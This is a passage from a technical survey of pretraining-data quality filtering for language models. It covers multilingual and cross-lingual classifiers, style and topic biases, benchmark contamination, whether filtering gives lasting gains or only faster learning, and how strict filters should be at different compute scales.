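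Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. The averages over ten tests were much closer (64.7 and 64.2), and Llama was slightly ahead on six of the ten.

### A separate classifier for each language

These projects filtered English text. For other languages, Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, so that the biases of one language would not affect the selection in another. Their positive examples included instructions with answers, conversations with assistants, translated MMLU questions and questions from professional exams.

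The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. They kept 10% of pages for the first three languages, but 56% for Arabic and 65% for Danish, because a stricter filter would have left too little text. Models trained on the best filtered data matched the MMLU score of models trained on unfiltered data with as little as 15% of the training tokens. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less.

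In French, the filter raised the score on ARC from 28.5% to 31.8% but lowered the score on Mintaka, a set of factual questions, from 7.1% to 4.4%. The choice of positive examples mattered here too. A classifier trained only on the exam questions led to worse models than no filter, perhaps because the set was small and narrow, with a German part that consisted mostly of driving-licence questions.

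Messmer and colleagues trained their filter on MMLU questions and tested the resulting language models on MMLU, which could inflate the scores. They did not deliberately train the language models on those questions, and they report that their method still outperformed the alternatives after they removed overlapping text. They released filtered data for 20 languages.

Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, adapted the FineWeb-Edu scale. A student graded 100 documents by hand, and the researchers used these grades to choose among two dozen combinations of language model and prompt language. They picked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a Romanian prompt, though its typical error was still about one point on the five-point scale. Gemma then graded over a million pages, which the researchers used to train a Romanian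 BERT-type classifier.

Negoiță and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3.5 and used them to continue training Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Romanian. The resulting model scored higher on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag than models trained on unfiltered text or on a similar amount of text chosen by an existing multilingual educational classifier. This is weak evidence that a classifier made for one language works better, because they trained only one model on each dataset.

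The Romanian and English classifiers also selected different subjects, so a grade of 3.5 evidently doesn't mean quite the same thing in both languages. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English pages, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English one reduced it. The filtered Romanian text had much less science and technology.

### One classifier for many languages

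Many languages have too few good examples to train their own classifier. One classifier can cover several languages because multilingual embedding models give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, whatever the language. *HPLT3-Edu-scores* uses this approach to provide scores for the educational value of web text in 36 languages.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested how well it works. They trained one classifier on examples pooled from many languages and compared it with classifiers made for single languages by Messmer and colleagues' method. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of the selected text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

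| Language | Pages kept | No filter | Single-language classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Spanish | 10% | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Spanish | 15% | – | – | 39.0 |
| French | 10% | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| French | 15% | – | – | 42.1 |
| Arabic | 10% | – | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| Arabic | 20% | – | 36.5 | 37.1 |
| Arabic | 56% | – | 37.1 | 37.6 |

The pooled classifier did better in Chinese and Spanish, and slightly worse in French at the same keep fraction. Turki and colleagues report a 1.2-point gain for French, but they compare the pooled classifier at 15% with the French one at 10%. They did not test the French classifier at 15%, so the looser threshold might account for the whole gain.

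The scores also vary by chance. Changing only the random sample used to train the classifier shifted the average by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic. The Arabic gain of 0.5 points is barely larger than the shift there, and Turki and colleagues advise caution about it. The pooled classifier also had more kinds of positive example than the single-language ones, which could explain part of its lead in Chinese and Spanish.

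The loosest filter worked best for Arabic. Keeping only 10% of the Arabic pages left so little text that Turki and colleagues had to repeat it ten times, and average accuracy fell whichever classifier they used.

Classifiers trained without French examples selected French pages about as well as one made for French. Pages chosen by a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic gave an average score of 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan gave 40.6%, although those languages are much closer to French. Both scores differ from the French classifier's by less than the 0.8 points that chance can produce. The Nordic classifier's selection did lower the HellaSwag score, from 48.8% without a filter to 46.7%, much as strict educational filtering had in English.

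Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier trained on French's close relatives may have learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But its positive examples came from a different mix of sources than the Nordic classifier's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Turki and colleagues also acknowledge that classifiers may transfer between languages by recognising formats that look similar across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or of questions with answers.

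In another experiment, they changed the negative examples, because random web pages include a lot of obvious junk that is easy to reject. They scored the corpus with a first classifier, then trained a second one to reject pages from just above the middle of the ranking, which were typically fluent but uninformative. This raised the French average from 40.9% to 41.7% with the French classifier, and the Spanish average from 38.6% to 38.9% with the pooled one. The gains are small enough to be chance, but the method targets pages that fluency tests miss, including much competent advertising.

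## 2025–2026: what the benchmark gains consist of

The classifiers of 2024 raised benchmark scores, but the gains could have several causes. The selected pages might be better written, or closer to the tests in subject and format. They might include some of the test questions. Or the filter might only have sped up learning, so that the model would have reached the same scores later without it. Gao warned in 2021 that a classifier's score is only a proxy for quality, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to find out what that proxy measures.

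### What an ideal classifier ranks

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) argues against a common explanation of what the classifier does in quality filtering. According to that explanation, developers would train on the reference set itself if it were large enough, and they use a classifier to find more text like it.

With equal amounts of reference text and crawl to learn from, an ideal classifier's score for page $x$ depends only on the ratio of its probability in the reference set, $p_{\text{high}}(x)$, to its probability in the crawl, $p_{\text{low}}(x)$:

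$$s(x) = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{high}}(x)}{p_{\text{low}}(x)}.$$

The score rises whenever $r$ rises, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by this ratio. Take two invented pages:

| Page | $p_{\text{high}}$ | $p_{\text{low}}$ | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.91 |

Page A is four times as likely as page B to appear in the reference set, so ranking by $p_{\text{high}}$ alone would put A first. The classifier ranks B first because pages like B are much rarer in the crawl. If the reference set contained questions and answers, A might be an ordinary forum reply and B a worked physics problem.

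Now suppose the filter keeps every page with a ratio of at least $\tau$, which is a share $k$ of the crawl. The kept pages appear in the same proportions as in the crawl, so

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{low}}(x)}{k} = \frac{p_{\text{high}}(x)}{k\,r(x)} \quad \text{if } r(x) \geq \tau,$$

and zero otherwise. With $\tau = 5$, all pages like A disappear, although they make up more of the reference set than pages like B do. A strict filter therefore leaves out whatever part of the reference set most resembles the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as an implicit filtering of the reference set, and they think it usually helps, because text that resembles a noisy crawl is more likely to be noise.

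### Higher scores from text less like the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, with several reference sets, including OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-rich documents), a collection of mathematical web pages, and the mixture of instructions and Reddit explanations from *DataComp-LM*. They also used the questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the selected pages, always with enough text that none had to be repeated during training.

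Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the mathematical reference set, however, the strictest setting did worse, probably because the pages had become too specialised. Accuracy was highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

They also measured each model's loss on the reference set, or how badly it predicted that text. If filtering worked by finding more text like the reference set, this loss should fall as the filter tightens. The loss kept falling only when ARC-Easy was the reference set; with all the others, it fell at first and then rose. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

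For a model that had learned its training text perfectly, the loss would be

$$H(\text{high}) + \text{KL}(\text{high} \,\|\, \text{kept}).$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference set, which filtering can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the kept pages differ from the reference set. A rising loss therefore suggests that stricter filtering eventually makes the training text less like the reference set. This is an approximation, because small models don't learn their training text perfectly.

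They divided KnowledgePile into ten equal bands by the classifier's score to see which reference texts the models were getting worse at. As the filter tightened, the loss on the highest band fell steadily while the loss on the lowest rose sharply. Averaging these opposite trends gives the fall and then rise in loss seen for the whole set. The higher bands were also closer to ARC-Easy in subject and wording, as measured by the embeddings the classifier used. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its performance on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

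Importance sampling, which does imitate the reference set, gave the opposite pattern. It sorts the crawl into clusters of similar pages and draws from them in the reference set's proportions. With OpenOrca as the reference set, it produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than the filtered models did but scored lower on ARC-Easy. It led to higher accuracy only when the reference set was ARC-Easy. Imitating a reference set evidently helps much more when the models are tested on that same set.

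Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether training on pages selected by a classifier could beat training directly on the reference set. Since OpenOrca is too small to train on without repetition, they used it to select the top 20% of the crawl and used the result as a new, very large reference set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1% of pages. The model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the model trained on the new reference set.

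They take this as evidence that filtering can improve on the reference set even when that set is large. But the reference set was filtered crawl text rather than a hand-picked collection, and the best-performing selection was twenty times as strict. Accuracy had usually risen with stricter filtering, so a fairer comparison would be with the first classifier's top 1%.

### A test of general quality

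If some pages are better in general, they should help a model with other kinds of text too. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A "clean" dataset passes if a model trained on it predicts "dirty" text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, \text{dirty}) \leq L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, \text{dirty}).$$

With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on clean text could at best match one trained on dirty text at predicting dirty text, since the latter would already be the best possible predictor. In practice, the model trained on clean text can do better, because a model may learn grammar faster from orderly sentences than from garbled ones.

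They first tried the test on data where the better text was obvious. They randomly reordered the tokens in some ordinary documents, scrambling a different share of the documents in each dataset. Models trained on less scrambled datasets mostly did better even on the more scrambled ones, except when their training data had no scrambled documents at all. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could save compute by running the test on small models.

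Training on pages that the OpenOrca classifier scored higher did not consistently help models predict lower-scoring pages. When separate score bands were compared, models trained on average-scoring pages predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands did. This may be because the average-scoring pages were more varied.

This is good evidence against reading the score as a general measure of quality, though the filter may still be useful to a developer who cares more about science questions than about predicting web pages. The choice of reference set also mattered. No set was best on every benchmark, although the *DataComp-LM* mixture did reasonably well across them. The best fraction of data to keep showed no clear trend as models or training runs grew.

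Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that developers should use filters to remove bad text in bulk rather than to search for a tiny "golden" subset. That advice fits their loss results better than their ARC-Easy results, where the smallest subsets usually did best.

### Length and Wikipedia style

A classifier can use any feature that separates its positive examples from its negative ones, even one unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most pages in RedPajama-V2, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier trained on OpenOrca gave short pages higher scores. The bias remained when they selected OpenOrca texts of different lengths, and disappeared only when they chose similarly short negative examples. The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this bias.

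Classifiers trained on a language model's grades have no reference set to copy, but they can still reward a style. To test this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model with 72 billion parameters rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three educational classifiers:

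| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mistral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten pages higher average scores than the originals in all 26 subject areas checked. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 3 after their originals had scored 2 or less.

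Some of this increase may be justified. FineWeb-Edu's grading scale gives a point for coherence, and a rewrite that reorganises muddled text could make it more useful for teaching. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. Even so, the gain across every subject suggests that the classifiers' scores depend partly on an encyclopaedic style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that someone could exploit this to slip propaganda into training data.

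The researchers also had students grade 100 pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale, with three students per page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that part of the problem lies in the Llama model's grades, not only in the small classifier that imitates them.

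### Topic and format as hidden choices

A filter that removes most shop pages and keeps most science lessons changes the mix of topics and formats in the data, even if it also picks the better lessons. Wettig and colleagues measured how much of the benchmark gain comes from this change alone. They had sorted a 200-billion-token crawl sample into 24 topics and 24 formats, for 576 combinations. For each of two quality filters, they calculated each combination's share of the selected pages, then drew random pages from the unfiltered sample in the same shares.

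The random selection has the filter's mix of subjects and formats but none of its judgement about individual pages. The table compares models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 29 billion tokens:

| Training pages | MMLU (%) | Average of nine tests (%) | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 30.3 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
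| Random pages, same mix as FineWeb-Edu | 33.2 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| *DataComp-LM* filter | 33.4 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| Random pages, same mix as *DataComp-LM* | 32.0 | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of subjects and formats recovered 84% of its average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU, so most of that filter's improvement came from changing the mix. Copying the *DataComp-LM* filter's mix recovered only 35% of its average gain. Most of the rest must have come from the filter's choice of pages within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the *DataComp-LM* filter may detect things their categories miss, such as spelling mistakes or factual errors.

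Training on random pages that copied FineWeb-Edu's mix raised perplexity on held-out text by only 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the filter itself. The random pages thus gave most of the benchmark gain with less than a third of the increase in perplexity.

Since the mix matters so much, a developer could choose it deliberately. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would work best for MMLU and HellaSwag, the passage-ending test. The best mix for MMLU had far more science and technology, academic writing, and forum questions with answers, while the best one for HellaSwag had more tutorials and more about hobbies, fashion and beauty. Fashion was among the subjects that several filters removed most often, according to the audits of whose pages they discard.

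Training on random pages, in a mix of subjects and formats chosen for both tests, gave an average of 54.6% across the nine tests, slightly above the 54.2% from the FineWeb-Edu filter alone. Using the filter to pick pages within that mix raised the average to 56.2%. It also raised the HellaSwag score to 62.5%, from 56.0% with the filter alone and 57.5% with no filter. The filter's usual loss on HellaSwag therefore comes largely from its choice of subjects and formats, and a developer can reverse that loss while still using the filter.

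Topic alone recovered 29% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and format alone 33%, but together they recovered 84%, more than the sum of their separate gains. The researchers tuned the mix to two of the nine tests, though they used separate training and validation questions, and average scores also rose on most of the other seven. They caution that the predicted mixes rest on small, noisy runs and may not suit larger models. The percentages are uncertain for the same reason.

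### Filtering for good writing

Because of these results, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, wanted a filter that favoured good writing in general rather than educational value. They hoped this would make their models less specialised in benchmark questions. The team, at the French computer science institute Inria, built French and English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

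They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality. Its instructions covered accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader. They then trained a multilingual BERT-type classifier to reproduce the labels. These are its results on 10,000 pages:

| Llama's label | Classifier: low | Classifier: medium | Classifier: high |
|---|---|---|---|
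| Low | 922 | 463 | 77 |
| Medium | 203 | 5,219 | 623 |
| High | 32 | 531 | 1,930 |

The classifier labelled 2,630 pages high, including 1,930 of the 2,493 that Llama had labelled high, which gives a precision of about 73% and a recall of about 77%. If a filter kept only the pages that the classifier labelled high, 7.6% of the discarded pages would be ones that Llama had labelled high (the false-omission rate), compared with 24.9% if pages were discarded at random. Most of the mistakes were between neighbouring labels, and the classifier gave a high label to only 77 pages that Llama had labelled low. These figures measure agreement with Llama, not with people.

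The finished Gaperon models did well at writing and poorly on benchmarks. To test writing, the researchers had several models continue truncated stories, research abstracts, French financial news and French book summaries. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 graded the continuations for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, and chose the best one. It clearly preferred the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model on both French collections, and also rated it above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on the abstracts.

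The benchmark scores of similar-sized base models look very different:

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | English average (%) | French average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 4 | 52.0 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 62.8 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 4 | 57.3 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 65.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 65.7 |

Filtering for educational value seems to improve exam scores. The evidence that filtering for good prose improves writing is less certain, because it depends on a model as judge. The judge came from the same family as the model that labelled the training pages, and both were instructed to reward grammar and coherence, so its scores may reflect a preference the two models share. Gaperon was also trained on far more French text than OLMo 2, which would help its French writing whatever the filter.

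Godey and colleagues list several other possible causes of the low benchmark scores, including lower numerical precision during training, the way they packed documents together, frequent changes to the data mix, and too few instructions and worked problems late in training. They don't think these mattered much, but they lacked the resources to test them at full scale.

Gaperon also reports a small experiment that gives better evidence about the filter. It trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. The models trained on the classifier's top 10% of pages and on FineWeb-Edu had the two highest averages across five English tests, and both sets of pages were used in the final training data. The classifier therefore didn't obviously harm benchmark scores when tested separately, although the five tests did not include MMLU. Gaperon does show that a model can write continuations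 a judge rates highly and still score 5 to 13 points below similar-sized models on MMLU.

### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the web with their answers. A filter that favours clear questions followed by short explanations tends to keep those pages, so it could unintentionally increase benchmark contamination. Godey and colleagues tested this by mixing 35 questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks, each with its solution, into 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages. They then ranked the combined set with four quality classifiers.

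The *DataComp-LM* classifier ranked every question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high. The Gaperon classifier, whose labels had not rewarded educational value or question-and-answer format, did not noticeably raise their rank.

If a filter keeps a share $k$ of all pages and a share $q$ of the pages with leaked test questions, the leaked pages become $q/k$ times as common in the training data. A filter that keeps 5% of pages, including all the leaked ones, makes the leaked ones twenty times as common. *DataComp-LM* kept 10%, so the increase would be tenfold if it kept every leaked page. The real increase is probably smaller, because the test questions in this experiment were clean, separate documents, while a leaked question on the web may be surrounded by menus, comments and advertisements.

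Godey and colleagues also searched the training data of two open models for the exact text of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the data for the first OLMo model and 24% in the data for OLMo 2, whose developers had used the *DataComp-LM* classifier. The datasets differ in other ways, and some matches mean little, such as those for a question that reads only "Which of the following statements is true?"

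Finding a benchmark question in a model's training data doesn't prove that the question raised the model's score. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data was not searched, also scored higher on the same questions, by 5.4 and 8.4 points. Those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into the other models' training data too.

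The Gaperon team deliberately continued training its model on data that included the benchmarks' test sets, to measure how much contamination can raise scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 52.0% to 64.9%, while the grades Llama 3.3 gave its stories fell somewhat. Test questions had to make up about 16% of this late training data before the model's average matched that of Qwen 2 7B, a strong rival. Accidental leaks are surely a far smaller share, so they are unlikely to explain most of a filter's gain, though leaks early in training may be easier to memorise.

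Direct checks also suggest that the gains do not come from test questions in the training data. *DataComp-LM* reports that the MMLU score rose slightly when the model was retrained without passages that overlapped with the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports similar checks on a different filter, which selects pages by their vocabulary. In one check, removing 163 test items that shared a 13-word sequence with FineWeb-Edu changed the filter's advantage only from 2.05 to 2.10 points. Neither check would catch reworded questions.

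Contamination has become a serious problem for comparing base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports leaks of 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test. One base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered an MMLU algebra question and then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers. The matching order suggests that the model had trained on a copy of the whole test, which a quality filter might let through. The paper proposes marking every leaked example wrong and recalculating the scores.

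### A better model or a quicker one

Even if none of the gain comes from leaks, it could still be temporary if a model trained on unfiltered data would catch up with more training. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish lasting gains from temporary ones. Curation, their term for choosing or reweighting training data, gives "advancement" if it improves the best result a model can reach with unlimited data, and "acceleration" if the model reaches the same result with less data.

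They argue that advancement requires a gap between the uncurated training data and the target, meaning the text or tasks that the developer cares about. The reason is simple. Let $\theta_0$ be the model that fits the uncurated data best. If the target loss is the same function as the uncurated training loss, then $\theta_0$ already has the lowest possible target loss:

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \geq L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

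In the long run, no selection of pages can improve on that result, only help a model reach it sooner. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiment, the clean text that helped with scrambled text must have done so by speeding up learning, since perfect training would have removed its advantage.

If the target does differ from the training data, selection can improve the final result, provided the available pages include some that reduce the difference. To estimate this before spending money on a filter, Wang and colleagues train one uncurated model and compare its loss on the target with its loss on its own training data. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so they subtract the same difference for a reference model that never trained on that data. With a single target, the measure is

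$$\Delta = \left| \left(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{uncurated}} - \left(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{reference}} \right|.$$

A value well above zero suggests room for improvement, while one near zero suggests that curation will only reduce the amount of data needed. However, two quite different kinds of text can have similar losses by chance.

The first test used mixtures of seven sources, such as web pages, books and code. When the target and the uncurated mix both weighted every source equally, $\Delta$ was 0.076. Partway through training, one optimised mix led by 3.5 points of perplexity, but the lead had disappeared by the end. The five optimised mixes finished with perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal weights.

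Then they removed one source, Common Crawl text, from the training data and made it the target. $\Delta$ rose to 0.468, and all five methods reduced perplexity from 49.19 to about 40 or 41, mainly by giving more weight to similar sources such as C4. The advantage showed no sign of shrinking. In a third test, small sources ran out and training had to repeat them. The optimised mixes helped there too, by reducing the repetition. One method gave similar results with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, although its gain on the missing source was smaller.

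The second set of experiments is closer to quality filtering. Wang and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, or on the 60% that a selection method chose. They averaged accuracy over eight tests, mostly of mathematics:

| Selection method | Target: more of the same web pages ($\Delta$ = 0.016) | Target: maths problems with solutions ($\Delta$ = 0.158) |
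|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Random 60% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Three methods that ignore the target | 14.3–14.9% | 14.3–14.9% |
| RHO-1, which uses the target | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| BLADE, which uses the target | 17.5% | 31.3% |

The three methods in the third row score examples without using a target, and they did worse than random selection. The other two helped greatly, but only when the target differed from the training pages. BLADE's gain over keeping everything grew from 0.3 to 14.1 points as maths problems gradually replaced the web pages in the target.

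These models are small, and a lead that lasts to the end of one experiment might shrink in a longer one. Wang and colleagues did not test the FineWeb-Edu or *DataComp-LM* classifiers, but they class *DataComp-LM* among the methods that aim at a target implicitly, by relying on language models that have already learned something about the target.

If that is right, quality classifiers can give lasting gains on exams, because exam questions differ from the average web page but resemble some pages. Unfiltered web text already matches the web as a whole, so for predicting it the classifiers could at best reduce the training needed. So far, models trained on the FineWeb-Edu filter's selection predict ordinary web pages less well.

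Much of the published evidence can't show whether filtering only helps a model learn from fewer tokens or also raises the score it can eventually reach. Messmer and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered text matched one trained on unfiltered text with as little as 15% of the training tokens, but the unfiltered model might still have reached the filtered model's final score with more training. To find out, developers would have to keep training both models on fresh text and see whether the difference on a test such as MMLU narrows.

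## 2025–2026: how much to discard, and the move to weighting and rewriting

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer training a model for longer may run out of filtered pages and have to repeat them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how strict a filter should be for training runs of different sizes. Some developers also moved away from a single cut-off, either by sampling better pages more often or by rewriting poor pages instead of discarding them.

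### Why a cut that suits a short run fails a long one

If a pool has $P$ tokens, a filter keeps a share $k$ of them, and a training run uses $T$ tokens, the number of passes through the filtered text is

$$\frac{T}{kP}.$$

The best 10% of a 10-trillion-token pool is 1 trillion tokens, which is enough for a 1-trillion-token training run, but a 15-trillion-token run would go through it fifteen times. Returns diminish after about four passes. To stay within that limit, the longer run would need 3.75 trillion different tokens, so the filter would have to keep 37.5% of the pool.

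*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repeated text as adding to an effective amount of data, which has a ceiling that no number of further passes can raise. The last column of this table illustrates the idea with an invented rule, under which each pass is worth 90% as much as the one before:

| Pool kept | Different tokens (trillions) | Passes in a 1-trillion run | Passes in a 15-trillion run | Effective tokens in the 15-trillion run (trillions) |
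|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 15 | 7.9 |
| 37.5% | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 | 12.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

Under this rule, the strictest selection could never be worth more than 10 trillion fresh tokens. In the long training run, its tokens would have to be about 1.6 times as useful as the middle selection's to make up for the repetition. In the short training run, they would only have to be slightly better, because neither selection repeats anything.

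Mizrahi and colleagues note in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens. A 15-trillion-token run would go through that text about 24 times, even though Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC specifically for long runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when text is scarce, language models can do best when trained on unfiltered data.

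### The best keep fraction rises with compute

Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger training runs do better with looser filters, even when there is enough text to avoid repeats.

They openly designed their filter around benchmarks. They took training questions from ten standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and used an embedding model to rank a sample of 10 million web pages by similarity to each question. A page's score was its best rank for any question, so to score well it had to be very similar to one question rather than fairly similar to many. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample and used it to score the whole pool.

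On one pool, models trained on the *DataComp-LM* filter's selection needed 1.8 times as much computation to reach the same average accuracy as models trained on the benchmark filter's selection, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. After 1.4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark filter's selection averaged 66.5 on the ten target tests, against 64.8 with the *DataComp-LM* filter, but it scored lower on 39 other tests, averaging 44.2 against 46.3.

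The trade-off was much larger when the filter targeted a single test. In shorter training runs, models trained on data filtered for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, while those trained on data filtered for MMLU scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

To study strictness, Mizrahi and colleagues kept 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the tokens in Nemotron-CC. They measured computation in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that training requires. For $C$ operations, the best percentage to keep was roughly

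$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}.$$

Sixteen times as much computation therefore doubles the best keep fraction. The table applies the formula to example runs that use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb:

| Operations | Example model (parameters) | Training tokens | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.9 billion | 18 billion | 4% |
| $10^{22}$ | 9 billion | 180 billion | 13% |
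| $10^{23}$ | 29 billion | 580 billion | 22% |
| $10^{24}$ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 40% |

The models used to fit such curves took at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train, so the last two rows are well outside the tested range. If the formula held indefinitely, filtering would stop helping at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different curve may fit better as the keep fraction approaches 100%.

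They suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text and benefit from its variety. Model size seems to matter more than training length, because the best fraction of text to keep rose much more slowly when they trained fixed-size models on more tokens. A developer training a small model on 15 trillion tokens therefore can't use this formula to justify a loose filter, though a shortage of text may require one.

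The experiments also help show whether a filter makes a model better or only makes it learn faster. After 140 billion tokens, 7-billion-parameter models averaged 56.0 on the ten target tests without a filter and 62.3 with the benchmark filter. After ten times as much training, the averages were 63.3 and 66.5, so the gap had fallen from 6.3 points to 3.2. Part of the early lead was probably faster learning, although gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach their maximum. On MMLU, the *DataComp-LM* filter was still 8.5 points ahead of no filter after the longer run (63.1% against 54.6%), so its gain on exam questions may last longer.

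### Sampling better pages more often

A cut-off uses a page just above the threshold as often as the best page in the pool, and discards a page just below it. Weighting avoids this by making the number of times a page appears in training depend on its score. GPT-3's random keep rule was an early step in this direction.

If a group of pages has $N$ tokens and supplies a share $w$ of a run of $T$ tokens, each page in it appears $wT/N$ times on average. Suppose a developer sorts the same 10-trillion-token pool into five equal quality bands and chooses these weights for a run of 15 trillion:

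| Band | Share of training tokens | Average appearances per page |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 40% | 3.0 |
| Second | 30% | 2.3 |
| Third | 15% | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 10% | 0.8 |
| Worst | 5% | 0.4 |

The highest-quality pages appear eight times as often as the lowest-quality ones, but no quality band averages more than three passes. Keeping only the top 10% of pages would have meant repeating them fifteen times.

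*Olmo 3* combined both approaches. After rule-based filtering and deduplication, it used two methods to set the training mix. Token-constrained mixing chooses how much of each kind of text to use, given how much is available, and quality-aware upsampling repeats text with higher quality scores. The cleaned pool had about 9 trillion tokens and the final mix just under 6 trillion. Because the mix repeats some pages, this form of weighting must still have discarded more than a third of the cleaned pool.

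Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, sets its data weights by experiment. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes its pipeline, which started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion of these, and a check for benchmark answers removed another 13.66 billion. An embedding model assigned each remaining document to one of 40 topics, and a quality scorer placed it in one of five bands, making 200 buckets in total. The thresholds for the bands differ between prose, code and mathematics, so code doesn't have to resemble prose to score well.

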